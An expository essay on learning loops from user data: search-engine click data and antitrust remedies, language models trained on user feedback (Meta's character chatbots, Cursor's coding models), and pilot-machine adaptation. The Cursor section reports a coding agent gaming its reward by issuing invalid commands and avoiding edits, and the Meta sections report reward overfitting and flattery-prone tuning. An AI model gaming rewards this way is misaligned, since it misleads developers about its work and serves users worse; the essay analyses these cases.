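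These records are counts of how many past users entered a given query and then clicked on a given page. The counts affect later results directly when the program raises the score of a page that earlier users chose for the same query. They can also affect results indirectly, because engineers can retrain the scoring program on the records, which may change the results for every query.

Clicks depend on more than the quality of a page. People tend to read a list from the top, and He, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, note that a result's position has its own multiplying effect on clicks. In a simple model,

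P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(user clicks after looking).

Suppose that 90% of users look at the top result and 30% look at the fifth. If 25% of those who look at the top result click on it, and 50% of those who look at the fifth do, the click rates are 22.5% and 15%. A program that ranked pages by raw clicks would leave the weaker page at the top, where it would keep collecting clicks. This positive feedback would not improve the results, and recommender systems can similarly narrow what people see. Dividing each click rate by the probability that a user looks at that result recovers the 25% and 50%. Engineers can estimate those probabilities by showing the same page in different positions to different users.

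Most of the studies measure quality by the click-through rate. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the share of searches in which the user clicks on the top result. This measure always looks at the same position, so it should rise when the program puts a better page there. In the paper's logs from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, it did rise when the top result changed. But it is only a proxy for quality, because someone who just wants to check a date may read it on the results page and leave without clicking.

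### Following new queries

In browser logs covering hundreds of billions of searches on two engines, He and colleagues, all but one of them at Microsoft, found that queries with more past clicks have much higher click-through rates. But this correlation could exist even if the engines learned nothing from clicks, because popular queries may be easier. Many people type "facebook.com", for example, and they want one obvious page.

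To hold difficulty roughly constant, the researchers selected queries that were rare at first and then caught on, with fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months of the data and between 1,000 and 2,000 in the whole year. This gave about 8,000 queries on one engine and 10,000 on the other. They then calculated the click-through rate over successive blocks of 100 clicks. Every block contained the same queries, so a change in the mix could not explain a rise from block to block.

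The rate on the first engine began at about 67% and rose by 2.1 percentage points per 1,000 clicks (confidence interval 1.0 to 3.2). The rate on the second began at about 71% and rose at almost the same pace. The correlation across all queries had suggested a rise of about 20%. He et al. attribute most of that difference to easier queries, since learning appeared to slow after the first 1,000 clicks.

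Search results improved mostly because the engines moved the right pages up the list, not because site owners wrote new pages to meet new demand. About 98% of clicks went to pages the engine already had, and that share stayed the same as clicks accumulated.

Another problem with the design is that people who enter a query when it is new may differ from those who enter it later. Allcott and colleagues found that click-through on new Bing queries tends to fall over time for reasons unrelated to the ranking. They suggest that early searchers for a news story want to read about it, while later ones may only want to confirm a detail. If the same decline affected the earlier study, its figure of 2 points understates what the engines learned.

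How much 2 or 3 percentage points matter depends on how far apart competitors are. Both engines had click-through rates of around 70% on rare queries. He and colleagues suppose, only as an illustration, that a newcomer could reach 60% without any click history. Competitors would then differ by up to about 10 points, and 2 or 3 points would be 20 to 30% of that range. The 60% is a guess, and they concede that a major improvement in the algorithm could outweigh a larger incumbent's advantage.

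The same team tested whether clicks on one query help with others. Both engines gave excellent results for "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant" on what appeared to be the first time anyone had entered it, because they had learned about each part of the phrase from past searches. To find such connections on a large scale, the team built a graph of 4.8 billion queries and 3.3 billion pages, linking a query to a page if a user had clicked from one to the other. They grouped pages that drew clicks from similar queries and treated each group as a single intent. This reduced about 1.1 billion distinct queries to roughly 118 million intents.

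In a regression by He and colleagues, a thousand views of related queries predicted a rise of about 2 points in click-through, although the interval ran from almost zero to 4.5. When they restricted the amount of data, many of the links between queries disappeared. More data can therefore make old records useful for new queries, which is one way learning might compound. This doesn't seem to have cancelled the diminishing returns, since they conclude that both engines were already well into them.

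### Taking the data away

Klein and colleagues ran a more direct experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, changing only the amount of click data. In April 2020, Cliqz sorted a week of German users' queries into five groups by popularity, and the researchers drew 1,000 from each group. Cliqz then produced results for all 5,000 queries at 12 levels of click data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had, with the same index and scoring program each time.

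For 493 of the queries, people rated the top five results on a seven-point scale without knowing which engine had produced them. They rated Cliqz's results at five of the 12 levels (1, 10, 20, 50 and 100%), along with Google's and Bing's results for the same queries. On average, four people rated each list. As a second measure, the researchers calculated how far Cliqz's top five results overlapped with Google's. Both measures gave the same pattern:

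| Distinct queries, by popularity | Searches per query per week | Share of traffic | Effect of more click data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | levels off at about 20% of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | levels off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | levels off at about 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | still improving at 100% |
| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% | still improving at 100% |

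On popular queries, the raters found the three engines about equally good, so a small company's program could match Google's when it had enough clicks. On rare queries, Google's ratings fell slightly and Cliqz's fell a lot. The two rarest groups of queries made up 74% of the traffic, so Cliqz was rated clearly worse overall. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it would go out of business.

Klein and colleagues call their estimates conservative. A real engine with less data would also have a less well-trained scoring program and noisier counts, which the experiment left out. But they simulated smaller data sets by multiplying each count by the chosen percentage and rounding down, and the rounding pushes the estimates the other way. A page with ten clicks kept five at the 50% level, but a page with one click fell to zero at every level below 100%. An engine that lost half its records at random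 would keep that single click half the time. Counts of one are probably common among rare queries, so the rounding may exaggerate how much results for those queries were still improving as the data neared full size. The gap between Cliqz and Google on rare queries doesn't depend on the rounding, but it could partly reflect Google's better program or larger index.

Whether a query is rare also depends on the size of the engine. A query that Cliqz's users entered once a week may reach Google thousands of times. Allcott and colleagues found that about 39% of Bing searches in a year were for queries that users entered fewer than 100 times. Di He and colleagues estimated that more data would help significantly with perhaps half of all distinct queries but only 15% of searches. As an engine grows, a larger share of its searches are for queries where another click adds little.

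The kind of data may matter as well as the amount. In *Complementarities in Learning from Data* (2023), Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi studied Yahoo search logs and found that additional searches improved the results faster when the engine also had personal information, such as a user's browsing history. Their study was observational, so it is weaker evidence about cause than the Cliqz experiment.

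Xiaoxia Lei, Yixing Chen and Ananya Sen ran a randomised trial with a smaller Chinese search engine that received data from the country's market leader. When they cut the connection for some users, click-through on the engine's search suggestions fell by 4.6%. Klein and colleagues point out that the loss changed more than the data, because the engine's own algorithm had to adjust. The leader's data may also have depended on its software as well as its users' clicks. The trial therefore measures the value of access to a stronger competitor, and click data account for an unknown part of that value. It also tested only search suggestions, which may benefit from data differently from page rankings.

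### From better results to more users

Allcott and colleagues estimated both halves of the loop, the gain in quality from more data and the gain in use from higher quality.

For the first half, they followed 43,991 queries for a year after each first appeared in Bing's records. To remove the downward drift in clicks, they used only the changes in click-through that came from changes in the top result. This assumes that more data can affect clicks only through which results the engine shows and in what order. They found that click-through rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of past searches, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Their curve implies a gain of 1.5 points between 300 and 1,900 searches, close to the roughly 2 points in the earlier study by He and colleagues.

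They calculate that if Bing had Google's data, its click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, an increase of about 5.5%. In their model of the US desktop market, Google has 88.9% of searches and Bing has the rest, so Bing would have about nine times as much data. The exponent a, the percentage rise in quality from 1% more data, is then about 0.02. The slope of their curve at Bing's present size gives a higher value, just under 0.04.

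For the second half, the researchers recruited 2,354 desktop users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. When Google users were simply asked to choose a search engine, 1.2% chose Bing. The researchers offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks. Of these, 58% switched, and a third of the switchers stayed with Bing when the payments ended and they had to choose again. Many said that Bing was better than they had expected. Google users had apparently stayed away from Bing partly because they had never tried it, and improving Bing's results wouldn't attract people who never see them.

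For some people in the $10 group, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. They rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's market share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower. The standard error was 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points.

The researchers then simulated several changes to the market, first with quality fixed and then with the feedback from use to data to quality:

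| Change | Google's share without feedback | Google's share with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Users know both engines' true quality, pay attention and can switch freely | 75.8% | 75.7% |
| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| Google shares its data with Bing | not applicable | 88.9% |

Feedback changes the results by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. Allcott and colleagues estimate that it adds roughly 1% to the direct effect. If the total effect is 1/(1 − g) times the direct effect, where g is the loop gain, then a ratio of 1.01 means g is about 0.01, while runaway growth requires a g of 1.

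This estimate is uncertain, and they describe this part of their work as speculative. Its least reliable input is how strongly users respond to quality. When they used the strongest response their data allow, six or seven times their central estimate, feedback effects grew but remained minor. If g rises in proportion, it is still below 0.1. The sample consisted of people who take online surveys, and it left out mobile phones. The estimate also covers only feedback through click data. A successful search engine earns money that can pay for engineers and computers, and that feedback might be stronger.

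A weaker condition than runaway growth is that the yearly gain in quality keeps increasing, which requires a(1 + b) to exceed 1. If a is 0.04, b must exceed 24, so a 1% better click-through rate would have to bring more than 24% more searches. This threshold depends on how one measures quality. If one counts only click-through above 18.1%, the rate the fitted curve gives for queries without any history, a is between 0.1 and 0.16, and b must still exceed 5. The loop gain ab is the same on either scale, because changing the scale raises a and lowers b by the same factor.

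### A lead over rivals

Some economic theory predicts a much stronger effect on competition. Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, call a market data-driven if more user information makes further improvement cheaper. As Klein and colleagues summarise the model, such a market tips, meaning that one firm ends up with nearly all of it. Investors don't fund a challenger's better product because they expect the leader, with its lower costs, to copy it soon. The leader then has little reason to improve either, so in this model the data loop produces a monopoly and slower progress.

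In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage*, Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2023) distinguish learning across users from learning within one user's history. A search engine learns across users when it counts clicks on a shared query, because one person's click improves the results for the next. A record of one person's habits may improve only that person's results. It can still protect the leading search engine, because that person would have to start again with another one, but it doesn't improve a new user's first search.

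Allcott and colleagues accept that a search market could tip in principle, but they estimate that both links are too weak for this to happen between Google and Bing. They attribute much of Google's share to defaults, habit and people's low expectations of Bing, although they find that most people prefer Google. On their curve, a query with five past searches has a click-through rate about 5 percentage points lower than one with 5,000. That gap could keep a new engine out of the market, even though two large engines would gain little from more data. Their findings are therefore compatible with the results from Cliqz.

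Klein and colleagues propose the arrival of ChatGPT in Bing in 2023 as a rough test of whether a better algorithm can make up for a lack of data. They regard it as a huge investment in Bing's algorithm, yet global market shares hardly moved over the next two years, which suggests to them that it can't. But shares would also have hardly moved if most Google users never tried the new Bing, as one would expect from the experiment with paid switching, so market shares alone can't show which explanation is right.

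A dominant share also adds little to the leader's own capability. If Google took every search that Bing now handles, its data would grow by about 12%. If the curve that fits Bing also holds at Google's scale, Google's click-through rate would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point. Google's lead would widen mainly because Bing would lose its supply of new clicks and its results would gradually go stale.

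User data were also at issue in the US government's case against Google, which began in 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. He found that user data improve search results and that Google's exclusive distribution deals kept rivals from getting the volume of queries they needed to compete. According to Allcott and colleagues, his opinion also refers to internal Google experiments, which suggested that a significant fall in quality would not cost the company much revenue. This is evidence that users respond weakly to changes in quality.

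In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share data with competitors and to syndicate its results, which means supplying them for rivals to display. He also barred exclusive distribution contracts for six years, according to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. A rival can use click data to improve its own ranking, whereas syndicated results give it a finished answer, as the Chinese market leader's data may have done in part.

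Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned. It also wants the court to deny generative AI companies such as OpenAI access to the data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The remedies took effect in February 2026, but by May nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies would qualify. Mehta was still worried about delays at a hearing on 30 October (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

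In July 2026 the European Union adopted its own binding rules, which require Google to share anonymised search data with eligible rival engines and with AI chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). A query that only one person has entered may identify that person, so privacy rules tend to remove the records that small engines most lack. Google tried to strip more than 90% of unique queries from the shared data but failed, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). If the Cliqz results hold more widely, those records could make small engines noticeably better at rare queries. But the experiment with Google and Bing suggests that few people would switch unless something first got them to try the alternative.

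## Language models trained on their users' reactions

A search engine can reorder its list of pages after a click, but a language model writes each answer afresh, using the same internal numbers for every request. Its developers therefore have to turn people's reactions into changes to those numbers. This takes several steps, and at most of them someone other than the user decides which answer was better.

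### From a reaction to a changed model

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) popularised reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta applied a longer version of this process to the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

The company first logs conversations. It removes those that fail privacy and safety checks, prunes near-duplicates and adjusts the sample, for example by capping each character's share of the conversations at 3%. Paid annotators then read a conversation with two possible replies and pick the more engaging one. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some of the poor replies.

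The reward model learns from these choices. It gives each reply y to a conversation x a score, r(x, y). A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first reply:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

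where y_c is the reply the annotator chose and y_r is the other one. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Adding 10 to the scores of both replies leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores rank replies within one conversation but mean little across conversations. Meta's developers ran into this problem when they looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores. Long conversations scored low whatever their difficulty, and role-play and romance turned up four times too often. The developers switched to picking prompts for which several replies had widely varying scores.

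The reward model then shapes the chatbot in two ways. The developers generate several replies to each prompt, keep the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold, and train the chatbot to imitate it. Later they use reinforcement learning on new replies that the chatbot writes. In simplified form, this stage maximises

average r(x, y) − β × (distance from a reference model).

The second term penalizes the chatbot for drifting away from its earlier copies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, training could move the chatbot towards replies unlike any that annotators had judged, where the scores are unreliable.

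Finally, the developers test the candidate on standard benchmarks, compare its replies with those of the previous version, and run a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. If they release the candidate, its conversations go into the next set of logs.

### Paid raters and ordinary users

Annotators choose between two replies to the same conversation according to written guidelines, while users see one reply and usually give no feedback on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of messages in Meta's general chatbot receive a heart. At that rate, the presence or absence of a heart carries at most 0.011 bits of information per message, so it takes nearly 90 messages to match the one bit that an evenly balanced comparison can carry.

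On the other hand, users know what they wanted, whereas annotators have to guess. Han and colleagues, also at Meta, argue that annotators' guidelines reflect what researchers think people want. Han's team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. Users' reactions evidently follow a pattern that a model can learn.

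The team then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight their reward gave to predicted hearts. In an A/B test, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% compared with a weight of zero, and 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores, which came from reward models trained on annotators' judgments, both fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Han and colleagues nevertheless describe the 28% gain as achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

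The three chatbots were otherwise identical, so users' reactions caused the difference. But the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Under stronger optimisation, the chatbot ended its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so hearts reward a warm goodbye more reliably than a correct calculation.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

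The developers of Meta's AI characters also experimented with hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written comments and whether the user continued within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering. Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, though they may give one to the answer that follows, so a model trained on these ratings favours long answers over questions. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The developers connect this bias with the ChatGPT sycophancy episode. Some kinds of conversation also attract far more approval than others, so a model can predict approval by recognising the kind of conversation, regardless of the quality of the reply.

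Paid annotators therefore supplied the main signal. The developers kept only two user signals, thumbs up and continued conversation, and used them to help select examples for the model to imitate, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

Between January 2024 and April 2025 they built 15 versions, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The first seven preceded the public launch in July 2024. Of the eight released afterwards, seven did better than the model then in use in seven-day A/B tests. *CharacterFlywheel* gives these figures for three of them:

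| Version | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Breadth measures how regularly people engaged during the week. Depth measures how much they engaged on average, counting only those who engaged at all, so a better version can lower it by attracting light users. The company measured both on its own product, and neither is a measure of capability.

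Version 12 failed because training had fitted the chatbot too closely to the reward model. On users' traffic, the reward model scored the new version's replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions had usually won 50 to 65% of comparisons. On traffic from internal testing, the new version won only 43.7%. Its replies also contained many more emojis. The developers concluded that they had trained the chatbot to produce replies for which the scores no longer reflected what people liked. They now try to keep the win rate near 60% and below 65%, which also limits how much any one version can change.

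The reward model also went out of date quickly. A model trained on comparisons up to the late September 2024 batch agreed with annotators on 72.5% of test comparisons from that batch, but on only 56 to 58% of those from the next three batches, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining on newer comparisons restored accuracy on the newer batches and hardly changed it on older ones. In terms of the accumulating model of the flywheel, the data loses value over time, so developers need a steady supply of new comparisons just to keep the reward model as accurate as it was.

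### The missing control group

The published figures don't show gains growing from version to version, as they might have if each version had helped to make the next one better. Version 14 gained more breadth than version 11 but less depth, and there was a failure between the two. A chart of cumulative engagement slopes upward, but the developers say that model updates don't account for all of the rise.

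Several of the gains came from the engineers' own ideas. Letting users ask the characters for pictures raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. In version 10, the chatbot could also add pictures without being asked, which was the main reason for a further 2.1% gain. Changing the reinforcement-learning algorithm added 1.52% in a separate test. The A/B tests compare each new version with the one before it, so they measure the combined effect of everything the team changed between versions.

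To isolate the contribution of users, Meta would have needed to build another version with the same team, annotators, algorithms and computing power, but no user data. The closest experiment compared two chatbots that started from the same checkpoint, or saved state of the model. One trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is good evidence that fresh conversations help make a chatbot more engaging, but both chatbots trained on users' conversations, so it doesn't show how well the team would have done without any. The experiment also suggests that users mostly contributed situations to practise on, while annotators, through the reward model, decided what a good reply was.

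Capability went the other way before launch. Version 7 scored lower than the Llama model it came from on all eight benchmarks in the published comparison:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 86.0% | 66.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 79.5% |
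| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1% | 92.3% |

The other three are HumanEval, IFEval and ARC Challenge, with losses of about 2 to 3 points. Version 7 predates the public launch, so ordinary users' data did not cause the drop. Training for engagement on the judgments of annotators and testers is a more likely cause. The benchmark results cover only versions before the launch, so they can't show whether users' data later reduced or increased the loss.

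The chatbot did improve at one defined task, staying in character. In conversations with testers who mildly challenged it, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Most of that improvement also came before launch. Annotators had been marking and rewriting such replies, which is much more explicit feedback than a thumbs-up.

### A new coding model every five hours

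Code editors offer a more practical signal. A programmer who keeps a suggested edit has usually used it, and one who deletes it has probably found something wrong. The company Cursor trains two models on such behaviour. All the results below are Cursor's own figures, published without margins of error.

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

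0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore earns most by showing suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and withholding the rest.

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If Tab had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the benefit was in fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487.

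So the model mainly became more selective. Predicting when a guess is likely to be wrong is also an ability, and a crude filter would have removed some good suggestions too. Tab may have withheld almost only bad suggestions, or it may have withheld some good ones and made up for them by improving others. The two published percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Cursor's second model, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's work with the current version, converts their responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the result for losses of quality and releases it. The short cycle keeps the training data on-policy, or nearly so,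 meaning that the data come from the version being trained. The signal is still noisy, and the developers need large batches to make progress.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints. Cursor checks each version for regressions on its own benchmark, but reports no gain on that benchmark in its account of the training. An edit that remains in the code is better evidence of capability than a heart reaction, although it may also remain because it was small or because nobody looked at it closely.

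Composer twice learned to raise its reward without doing better work. It often has to issue commands to other programs, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid command. An invalid command therefore protected Composer from a bad score, and it began to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

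Cursor's researchers argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, and that each exploit becomes a bug report. They also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition leads to a better model. That is true, but both exploits arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted, and the loop kept rewarding them until an engineer intervened. A five-hour cycle can spread a mistake in the reward as quickly as it can deliver improvements.

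### Learning from what users write back

A written reply may identify a model's mistake, but it may also mix corrections and requests that the model should treat differently. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message that corrects a fact, asks for an analogy from the kitchen and requests an unrelated poem. The correction should change the answer for everyone, but the analogy suits only some readers, and the request for a poem has nothing to do with what was wrong with the answer.

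Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested how much the content of users' complaints helps in training a model. They took conversations in which users had complained about an answer from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote two sets of new answers, one from the original requests alone and one after also reading the first answers and the complaints. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set and tested them on questions outside the training data, from MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones.

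| Model and training conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using complaints in training helped in three of the four comparisons on the easier test and hurt in all four on the harder one, WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its untrained score of 26.0. In the other cases, most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the person wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. Praise was also an unreliable guide, since some users praised a model for complying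 with a harmful request.

In a reply to this work, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers score the answers. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Then they asked models to revise the answers with and without feedback, and did the same with real complaints:

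| Model and type of error | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

For real complaints where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, a strong language model acting as judge preferred that revision only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge often missed the improvement the user had asked for.

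The figures for planted errors are fairly reliable, because human checks agreed well with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the error. For real complaints, the agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The objection also applies only in part to the WildBench results, because the judge, GPT-4, scored answers to new questions and didn't have to decide whether a revision had addressed a particular complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise single answers, which did not improve the models themselves.

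In their tests, feedback raised the smaller model's success on planted errors by 35 percentage points and the larger model's by 9, because the larger model could find most of the errors without help. Better models will therefore learn less from complaints about the same kinds of mistake.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did change the model, and without a separate reward model. Their method calculates the probability of each token in an answer twice, once normally and once with the user's next message in view. The training signal for a token is

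A = log [p(token, given the conversation and the next message) / p(token, given the conversation)].

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The model might give a token from the unwanted part a probability of 0.5 without the complaint in view and 0.05 with it. The token's A is then log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the user's next message is about something else, the two probabilities are nearly equal and training changes little.

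The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations and tested them on separate benchmarks. Two versions of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 4 billion adjustable numbers, gave these results:

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 4B before | 4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
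| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which answer is better. On MMLU-Pro, which has fixed correct answers, one model gained 0.8 points and the other stayed the same. The choice of conversations mattered too. The 14,000 conversations came from a curated subset, about 3% of WildChat, that contained signs of feedback. With a random sample of the same size, the 8B model's score on mathematics and coding fell to 13.4 and its MMLU-Pro score barely changed.

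A further test shows that the improvement came from the users' messages. When the researchers trained the 4B model only to imitate the logged answers, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 58.1 to 51.2. But the users in these logs had been talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nobody gave the improved Qwen models back to users and trained them again on the new reactions, so Kleine Buening and colleagues measured one round of feedback rather than a loop.

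The clearest gain on a practical task comes from a small experiment with website design. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, recorded 24 people using websites that two models had built. A third model watched the recordings and listed the problems, a coding agent repaired the sites, and the researchers trained the original models on the repaired versions. They then had each model build 14 new websites, on which an automated agent attempted 184 tasks:

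| Source of feedback | Inkling Small | Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| Recordings of people | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| Recordings of a machine using the sites | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Comments that people wrote | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Inspection of the code | 71.7% | 83.2% |

Training on recordings of people using the sites helped more than training on their written comments. The comments were few, and training on them made one of the two models worse. The gains from recordings are promising, but if the tasks were independent, the margin of error on each would be about 7 or 8 percentage points. Having a machine click through the sites also helped almost as much as having people do it, with a difference of four tasks out of 184 for one model and two for the other. Where a machine can imitate users that well, improving the models may not require more users.

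### How much capability the data buy

The first premise of the flywheel argument, that use yields information developers lack, holds for language models. Developers can see from their logs what people ask for, which edits they keep and where they get stuck on a website, although such information becomes scarcer as models improve.

The second premise, that training on this information raises capability, has weaker support. Training reliably increases whatever the reward measures, whether heart reactions, engagement or accepted suggestions. On tests of capability, one round of training on carefully selected feedback has raised scores by a few points in some experiments and lowered them in others, mostly with small models. Companies with hundreds of millions of users may have stronger evidence, but Meta's and Cursor's published results don't include it.

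These experiments also don't give a value for the exponent a, the percentage gain in quality from 1% more data. The equivalent of the Cliqz experiment would be to train copies of one model on 1%, 10% and 100% of a company's user data, with the same annotators and computing power each time, and test each copy on tasks with known answers. A company that already logs its users' conversations could do this without collecting new data.

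## People and machines that adapt to each other

A chatbot's developers collect people's reactions first and change the model later. When a pilot steers an aircraft, or a paralysed person moves a cursor by thought, the person and the machine act together many times a second, and either may change as they do. The pair can therefore improve even if only the person changes. People in these loops can also take over the controls, which may teach a machine much more than a rating does.

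### The pilot who makes up for the aircraft

In the 1960s the control engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues studied people who had to keep an aircraft or a moving marker on target. People adjusted to each machine so that person and machine together responded in nearly the same way. Write H for the person's response to an error and M for the machine's response to its controls. McRuer's crossover model is then

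H(s) × M(s) ≈ ω_c e^(−τs)/s.

In this notation, dividing by s means adding up a signal over time, multiplying by s means taking its rate of change, and e^(−τs) is a delay of τ seconds. The pair closes a gap at a speed equal to ω_c times the size of the gap τ seconds earlier. If ω_c is 2 per second and the aircraft's nose is 3 degrees too low, the nose starts to rise at 6 degrees per second after τ seconds. The delay τ combines transmission delays with lags in the person's nerves and muscles, according to *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020).

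Dividing the formula by M gives the behaviour that each kind of machine demands of the person:

| What the machine does when the person holds the stick over | M | What the person has to do | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to a new position and stops | K | keep adding to the push while an error remains | (ω_c/K) e^(−τs)/s |
| Moves at a steady speed | K/s | push in proportion to the error | (ω_c/K) e^(−τs) |
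| Keeps accelerating | K/s² | push in proportion to how fast the error is changing | (ω_c/K) s e^(−τs) |

The product is the same in all three rows. If an engineer doubles the sensitivity K, the pilot pushes half as hard and the aircraft follows its target as well as before. A test of how well the pilot and aircraft stay on target could therefore give two machines the same score even if one is much harder to fly. To compare the machines themselves, an experimenter would have to remove the pilot, hold the pilot's behaviour fixed, or measure how hard the pilot was working.

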